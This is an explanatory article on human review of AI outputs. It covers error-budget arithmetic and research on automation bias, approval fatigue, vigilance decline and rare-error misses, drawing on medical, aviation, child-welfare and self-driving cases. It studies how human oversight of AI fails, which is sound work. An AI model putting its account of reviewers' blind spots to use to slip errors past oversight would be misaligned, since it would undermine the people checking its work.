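# Human review of AI outputs in deployed systems: how it fails and how to budget for its errors

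## Human review of AI outputs and the idea of an error budget

A patient in Utah asks to renew a prescription for an antidepressant. An AI system from the company Legion assesses the request and recommends a renewal, and a licensed physician checks the case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. That check is an example of human review, a step in which a person (the reviewer) can accept, change or reject an AI output or action. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the trial, requires the check for Legion's first 250 requests. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them before the rules loosen.

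Many organisations likewise deploy AI on the condition that a person reviews its outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, which found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The protection this gives depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewer notices. An organisation can estimate that number and set a limit on the mistakes that get through. Software engineers call such a limit an error budget.

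Human review is the part of human oversight in which somebody looks at particular outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. That definition also covers developers who watch aggregate behaviour over weeks and then retrain a model.

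### Four forms of review

When a reviewer must approve an action before it happens, an error takes effect only if the reviewer passes it, but every case that needs approval has to wait. Doctronic, another company in Utah, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines this way. In the first phase of its pilot, a physician approves every renewal before it is sent, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Software agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, need a rule for when to pause for approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two such rules. The application's designers can list in advance the actions that need approval, or the software that coordinates the agents can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost.

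Having people review only the uncertain cases saves some of that waiting. The AI settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's system sent 28% of cases to a physician in its first five months, for reasons such as a need for new laboratory work, and that the physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Unnecessary referrals take up time, but a wrong output that the system treats as clear is more dangerous because it never enters the review queue. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often cannot judge the limits of their own competence. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if its designers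 gave it no way to hand the case to a person. The length of the queue also depends on more than the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison in which two systems 0.3 points apart in accuracy needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability target.

With sampling afterwards, outputs take effect at once and reviewers check some or all of them later. Legion's next 1,000 requests go through retrospective review, where the agreement rate must be above 99%, and after that physicians check a random sample each month. Utah has since approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this pilot also has three stages of physician review. A later check can't prevent the error it finds, but it can limit the damage, and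 a random sample also gives an estimate of how many similar errors are in the outputs nobody reviewed.

In live supervision with takeover, a person watches a running system and takes control when it goes wrong, as drivers of semi-autonomous cars do. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS cites the crash as a case of a system working beyond its capacity, and adds that human judgement helps in such situations only if the operator has time to react and an interface that allows it. Errors are also harder to count in this form of review because there is no single output to accept or reject. An organisation has to count the moments when somebody should have intervened.

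### The service level objective and the error budget

Site reliability engineering, developed at Google, is the discipline of running large software services to a stated standard. It starts from an indicator, usually the proportion of events that are good. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service level objective (SLO) as a target value or range for such an indicator. The error budget is the share of events that the objective allows to fail. If 99.9% of requests must succeed, the budget is 0.1%. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a 99.9% objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 3,000 errors, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

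An error budget is meant to settle a disagreement between product developers, who want to release new code quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes because changes cause most outages. Under the procedure in Google's *Embracing Risk*, product managers set the objective, a monitoring system that neither side controls measures the result, and releases continue while some budget remains. Once failures have used it up, releases stop for a time and engineers work on making the service more robust. A target of 100% would rule out all change. The method also needs a written policy that commits the organisation to act on the error budget. Google warns that without such a policy, the objective is just another reporting metric.

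Other companies have adopted the practice, including the software firm GitLab, which describes its version in *Engineering Error Budgets*. For a service in which people check an AI's work, the equivalent budget is the number or share of wrong results the service may produce in a set period before it triggers an agreed action.

### When the failing part is a person's judgement

A failed web request usually leaves a trace, such as the server error codes that the monitoring software counts in Google's worked example of a mobile game. A physician who approves a wrong renewal leaves the same record as one who approves a right one. The reviewer may not feel any doubt either. In a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites, participants were confident while they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not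 have exposed the fault. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that oversight can be overloaded long before reviewers miss any particular failure. Complaints and incident reports therefore give a late and partial count of these errors.

Google's engineers faced a milder version of this problem in data pipelines, which can produce a wrong record without any error message. Google suggests either feeding in data whose correct output is already known or recomputing a sample with an independent, more expensive method. Similarly, a team can measure human review by placing known errors among real cases or by checking a sample a second time, more carefully. Both methods take expert time, so they cost far more than reading a server log.

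Unlike a monitoring system, a human reviewer can also spoil good work. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended prescription renewals and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Both objected in the other 3%, so the second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputes. These were the company's own physicians, and a request for more information is a mild form of rejection. Still, the figures are a reason not to count every reviewer's objection as an AI error.

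Errors also vary in seriousness. Google contrasts a contacts application that fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and would take the whole service down only in the second case. In prescribing, a needless delay and a dangerous renewal differ in seriousness at least as much. A single count of wrong results makes sense only if the errors counted are about equally serious.

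### The basic formula

Three rates describe a review step. The AI error rate, q, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer detects, so the miss rate is 1 − d. The false correction rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or makes wrong. A wrong AI output that passes review and takes effect is an escaped error. The final error rate counts escaped errors and false corrections together:

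final error rate = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f

Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs a month and its operator has promised that 98% of results will be correct. The error budget is then 200 wrong results a month. Suppose also that the AI's error rate (q) is 5%, reviewers catch 80% of its errors (d), and they spoil 1% of its correct outputs (f). The AI gets 500 outputs wrong, and reviewers catch 400 of them and miss 100. They also spoil 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs, so the total is 195 wrong results, just within the budget. If the catch rate falls to 60% and the other rates stay the same, the total rises to 295.

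| Monthly count | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs before review | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 300 |
| Escaped errors | 100 | 200 |
| False corrections | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong results after review | 195 | 295 |
| Budget | 200 | 200 |

The formula optimistically assumes that reviewers correctly repair every error they catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the US food-assistance programme, treats detection and repair as separate steps and gives each an 80% chance of success. If reviewers in the example repaired only 80% of the 400 errors they caught, another 80 wrong results would remain, for a total of 275. Weak repair can do as much harm as weak detection. When people in the simulation checked only the cases that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if detection fell to 60%, and the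 same number did if successful correction fell to 60%.

False corrections matter more as the AI improves. If a better model brought q down to 1% while d and f stayed the same, the AI would make 100 errors a month, and reviewers would let 20 through and spoil 99 correct outputs. Review would raise the number of wrong results from 100 to 119. With these values of d and f, review breaks even at an AI error rate of about 1.2%.

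Even above that point, review can cost more than it saves. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when it is worthwhile. Rewritten in terms of the AI error rate, q, the rule is that review has the lower expected loss when q is greater than r + c/L, where r is the error rate after review, c is the cost of one review and L is the loss from one error. In the example, review reduces the error rate by 3.05 percentage points, from 5% to 1.95%, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 33 times as much as a review.

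### A recent proposal with little published practice

Error budgets are established practice for software services. People began applying them to AI decisions in the past year or so, and the published versions mostly leave out reviewers' errors. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) set a budget equal to (1 − SLO) multiplied by the number of decisions, and count an agent's invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns against it. The agent gains autonomy while enough of the budget remains and moves back towards human review as it runs down. To their knowledge, nobody had previously stated that link between budget and autonomy as a governance mechanism. Their formula has no term for what reviewers miss, although the framework responds to a shrinking budget with more review. It does separately require that oversight capacity keep up with the agents.

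In *Your AI Agent Is Available, Fast, and Making Terrible Decisions*, reliability engineer Rob Fox proposes "judgment SLOs", which track the share of AI decisions that people reverse. The sample configuration sets a target of 5%. Override data already exist wherever people review, so the proposal is easy to try. But the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers reject or change, rightly or wrongly, depends on the reviewers as much as on the AI. In the example above, reviewers override 495 outputs a month when they catch 80% of errors and 395 when they catch 60%. Fox's measure therefore improves from 4.95% to 3.95%, even though the number of wrong results rises by half.

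Utah's thresholds, which are in actual use, resemble an error budget. Legion is allowed at most four disagreements between physician and AI in its first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000, and a later stage of looser review depends on the result. But counting disagreements misses any error that both the physician and the AI have accepted. Research provides little further guidance. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is conceptual argument or controlled studies with largely artificial checking tasks.

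### Five places where review fails

The catch rate is the least certain number in the formula, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to the AI. People tend to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system fails to flag, which is known as automation bias. They also check requests less carefully as they answer many similar ones, which is called approval fatigue, and long runs of correct outputs give them little reason to stay alert.

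Even an attentive reviewer can fail if the review screen omits necessary information. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs to see when deciding, including the evidence, its origin and the machine's uncertainty. Without these, the reviewer can judge little beyond whether the output seems plausible. Volume is a separate problem, since agents can produce work faster than any team can read it.

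Human review can also fail because of the organisation around the reviewer. The EDPS describes operators who hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Reid and colleagues add that people who only supervise may eventually lose the skill to do the task themselves, and with it the ability to recognise a wrong answer.

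## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs that the AI proposes

Psychologists began to study automation bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault diagnosis from pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed it to people using the machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. If they are right, reviewers go wrong before they make a decision, when they stop looking for information.

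Suppose a radiologist is checking an AI's reading of a mammogram, and the AI's rating is already on the screen. The radiologist anchors on that rating, adjusting from it instead of building one up from the image. Because a plausible answer is already there, the radiologist spends less time searching for evidence against it and may look mainly for features that would confirm it. If the rating is wrong and the sign of the error is one the radiologist would have had to search for, the radiologist misses it.

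Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a wrong suggestion, as when a physician approves a dangerous prescription renewal because the AI recommended it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the AI gives no warning about a drug interaction and the physician therefore never looks for one.

### The flight-task experiment

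Much of the later research goes back to an experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design most fully. Eighty students performed a simulated flight on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told this group that the map and gauges were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

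The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), so they caught only 35%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

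On average, these students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, but they followed it anyway. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without the aid, because it helped them on the events where its prompts were correct. An aid can thus raise total accuracy while lowering accuracy on the cases it gets wrong, and an organisation that tracks only the total will not notice the drop.

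Skitka then asked whether people had seen the gauges and dismissed them, or had not looked. In three further studies, 200 students read scenarios about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant in which a computer and the gauges disagreed. Each scenario stated how reliable the two sources were. With both sources in plain view, the students showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had mostly failed to check the gauges. However, when only one source recommended acting, students leaned towards that source, and the aid in the flight task always recommended acting. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting.

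Professional pilots made the same mistake in a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire message, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they answered that such a message alone was not sufficient grounds for doing so. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer's own description of how they check outputs is therefore weak evidence of what they do.

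### Experience helps when the AI is wrong

An early test with medical AI came from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks, with an AI's suggested rating beside each image. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

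| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI was right, and experience made a difference only when the AI was wrong. An organisation that compares its reviewers on routine cases could therefore easily fail to see which of them catch errors. Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images that the AI had labelled wrongly.

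Automation bias probably explains only part of the drop. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the study compares images with right and wrong suggestions and has no readings without AI. If the wrongly labelled mammograms were also harder to read, the radiologists would have misrated some of them unaided.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm. In 63% of readings without AI, inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the marked place, compared with 23% with AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, which could be chance. For very experienced readers, it was 63% both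 times.

There were only three readers at each level, so the exact percentages mean little. But the scans were identical, so case difficulty can't explain the change. The software also helped the novices, who found 100% of the real aneurysms with it, up from 69% without it. All groups read faster with it, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Many readers assumed that the software was tuned to miss nothing and worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked, which makes omissions more likely.

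### Physicians who had learned to question AI

Reviewers might do better if they knew how AI systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

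Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The average over all six cases understates how badly physicians did on the three with flawed advice. If the physicians who received flawed advice did as well as the others on the three sound cases, and all six cases were equally hard, their leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the flawed cases. However, the trial had no group without AI advice, so these figures don't show how the physicians would have done alone. Some of the gap between the groups reflects the help that correct recommendations would have given.

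### An AI that got steadily worse

A reviewer might reasonably trust a system that has been right for months. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when such a system breaks, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with suggestions from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but had edited its suggestions so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and none in the last ten.

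Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so the catch rate there was also 58.3%. That is a poor result, because each question had two possible answers and tossing a coin would catch half of the errors.

Half of the participants classified each recording once before they saw the AI's suggestion and again afterwards. Their unaided accuracy showed no significant decline over the four blocks, and from the second block onwards it was higher than accuracy with the AI. So they could classify many recordings correctly by ear, but gave up correct answers after seeing the suggestion. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine. Only six of the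 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

In a real malfunction, the AI's accuracy would rarely fall so neatly to zero. In the last block, the researchers also played the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as an extra clue that something had broken. This makes it hard to tell how much of that block's result comes from the wrong suggestions alone. The participants also had little information besides the recording, whereas a physician in a clinic can examine the patient.

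Still, 58% is close to the 60% catch rate at which the service in the earlier worked example exceeded its error budget by almost half. An operator who assumes a catch rate of 80% therefore needs some evidence for it, even though the laboratory figure is not an estimate for any particular service.

### Would a colleague's mistake mislead them as much?

Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may make the same kind of error. If so, these experiments measure the effect of bad advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for it.

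The medical experiments above can't resolve the objection. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice, while Kim and colleagues and Schlicker and colleagues had a baseline without AI but no human adviser. To resolve it, researchers would have to randomly assign three versions of the same cases: one with no suggestion, one with a wrong suggestion attributed to an AI, and one with the same wrong suggestion attributed to a colleague. The difference in results between the AI and colleague versions would be the effect of automation, and the difference between the colleague version and no suggestion would be the effect of wrong advice itself.

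Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with two of those three versions. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told them it came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were correct, so teachers could find the fair mark with little more than counting.

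When teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one, compared with 1.6 points when they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, the average gap was 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that chance could easily explain.

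This gives Zwaan and colleagues considerable support. The AI label made a difference only when the suggested mark was too harsh, and even then most of the gap remained when teachers were told the mark came from a colleague. The result does not prove them right, because every teacher saw a suggested mark and some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement about grading. The extra deference to the AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

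The dispute matters for choosing a remedy but hardly matters for an error budget, since an escaped error counts the same whatever led the reviewer to accept it. If any wrong draft misleads people, then neither warning reviewers about AI in particular nor having a junior employee write the drafts instead will help much.

### Rejecting correct outputs

Reviewers can also trust the AI too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. The grading experiment could not measure needless correction, because it included no correct marks that a teacher could wrongly change.

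In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right 90% of the time and the people using it were right 81.5% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. These two numbers set limits on the false correction rate, f, which is the share of correct suggestions that participants rejected. The participants' final error rate was 18.5%. If they caught none of the AI's errors, those errors account for 10 points, and the other 8.5 points came from correct suggestions they rejected. Since 90% of suggestions were correct, f was at least 8.5/90, or about 9.4%. If they caught all the AI's errors, the full 18.5 points came from rejecting correct suggestions, and f was 18.5/90, or about 20.6%.

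At a false correction rate of 9.5%, reviewers in the worked example would spoil about 900 correct outputs a month, more than the 500 the AI gets wrong. Reviewers in a working service may know their task better than a mixed group of students and doctors listening to isolated heart sounds. But the radiologists in the mammogram study also departed from a correct suggestion about one time in five, though the choice between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement.

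Specialists also reject good advice from AI. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) covers 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases when they read alone, and only slightly fewer with the AI's help. Most of their errors were in a subtype that is hard to recognise, and they kept making these errors despite the AI's advice. Sánchez cites a similar result for written cases from an earlier generation of models. Physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

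Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether oversight has succeeded. The first is whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is whether they do no worse than the person alone. No block of their experiment met both. While the AI was reliable, people made its results less accurate. After it became unreliable, people improved on its results but still did worse than they would have without it.

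### Asking reviewers to judge first

Hiding the AI's answer until reviewers had given their own made no difference overall in a study by Schlicker and colleagues. This approach could reduce anchoring, and it is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think a case through before they can rely on the machine. The researchers had assigned half of their participants to judge first because they expected it to help. In the last block, where all of the AI's suggestions were wrong, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start.

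Other research points the other way. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises an experiment in which Xu and colleagues tested an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions with nearly 800 people. Both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the tool when they saw its recommendation first, and deference was particularly strong when its explanation also came first.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. Judging first may protect people who feel sure of their answer. Skin conditions are familiar to primary care physicians, whereas nearly half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience. The heart-sound participants also had to answer again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a person who is unsure may take disagreement with a 96% accurate machine as evidence that their first answer was wrong, and abandon it.

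Reviewers often accept wrong outputs that an AI proposes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* had ten trainee radiologists rate mammograms alone and then again with AI output, and they changed only 9.7% of 2,230 readings. The share of suspicious cases they identified, judged against an expert panel, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No one in the study saw the AI's output before making their own rating, so the study can't show that the order affected the results.

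Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's output do the whole task and then compare, so much of the time saved by the AI is lost. In return, the organisation gets a record of what its reviewers would have decided alone. Schlicker and colleagues used this kind of record to see that people were abandoning correct answers.

### Warnings, training and accountability

Another approach is to tell reviewers which outputs to check most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians were given six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a green, amber or red accuracy rating for each case, which the researchers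 calculated by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. The
 group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is useful, but "nudge" understates what the physicians received. A rating that differs from case to case carries new information about which recommendations are wrong, so the trial in effect tested a second automated check that reports to a person. How well this works elsewhere depends on whether the other models detect the error. They may be good at detecting mistakes that a researcher has planted, but mistakes that several models tend to share would get a green light, which would reassure the reviewer.

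General reminders to be careful do less. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs, and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions on average. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect. Adding a second crew member did not help either, even though both people were responsible for monitoring. Students whose training stressed that they must verify every instruction did not do significantly better than those told only that they could. Training that explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them did help. Students with that training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and they missed just as many unannounced events as the other students.

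This fits the trial in Pakistan, where physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm by an unknown amount.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues made airline pilots accountable for their performance, they found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Telling reviewers that they are responsible for the outcome may therefore not make them feel accountable.

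### The child-welfare hotline

Most of these experiments used planted errors and artificial conditions. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how experienced staff handled wrong outputs in real work. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

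The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by returning zero where a family had a history. Many scores were right or nearly right, but others were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did, using data up to December 2017.

The workers used their own judgment as well as the tool. When the tool labeled investigation as mandatory, they sent 66% of cases to be investigated, and 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The results supported their choices, as social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families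 whose scores were too low, against 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

The tool did influence workers' decisions. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. They used the score but still overrode it selectively, which is what organisations hope human reviewers will do.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have calculated. A child whose correct score is low may still need a visit, so the 57% is not a miss rate, and the other results don't convert directly into a catch rate either. The 57% is only nine points below the figure for all cases with the label, which suggests that workers had trouble recognising false alarms or thought it safer to investigate anyway. The study is also retrospective, so other differences between the cases may have contributed.

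De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught the tool's mistakes in large part because they had access to independent information. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which contained the correct family history even when the tool had read it as zero. Access can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the flight task had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them and often did not look at them. The hotline workers, though, had done the job for years without a score and were used to reading the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would catch as many of its mistakes.

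## How attention falls when errors are rare and approvals are frequent

The hotline workers in Allegheny County heard each call themselves and had to make a decision about it. Many people who review AI outputs have a duller job. They may see hundreds of good outputs before a bad one, and by then they may have stopped looking closely, even if they know the work well enough to recognise the error.

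Psychologists have known for decades that people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, and that they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers have studied approval fatigue, which comes from answering many similar requests, for much less time. The three effects tend to occur together, because a reviewer on a long shift with an accurate AI sees many requests and few errors. But they need different remedies. For example, a break can restore attention after a long watch, but errors will still be rare when the reviewer returns.

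### Time on watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to the US National Academies, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

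Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, and so could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research since then in *The vigilance decrement*.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the usual framework for such experiments, separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a signal from the background) from the criterion (how much evidence the person needs before reporting one). A person may also miss signals by looking away or thinking about something else. Klein and Feltmate conclude that the criterion often becomes stricter during a watch. They think some apparent losses of sensitivity are artefacts of attention lapses or of experiments with almost no false alarms, but they don't rule out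 real losses.

The signals in these experiments are brief, whereas a radiologist or an editor can look at a case for as long as necessary, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. The vigilance decrement therefore applies most directly to live supervision, where there is little time to intervene.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the last seconds before the crash.

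The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going 44 mph. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to then hold back emergency braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over during that second, but the system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

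The operator had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about one second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and ruled out fatigue. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route. The NTSB described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of watchfulness that develops when a system usually works. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

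Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. A second person might have noticed the phone, although working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's flight task.

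### Rare errors

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of trials. Searchers missed 7% of targets when they were common and 30% when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies in which even trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when they were rare.

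Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. The average is probably too high, since smaller studies tended to find larger effects, and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

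The effect was larger when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. With rare targets, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. An organisation that tells its reviewers about each correct approval may therefore be teaching them to expect no errors. Mackworth's finding that feedback helped people on watch seems to conflict with this. But those people were trying to stay attentive to brief signals, and the feedback may have helped by keeping them engaged.

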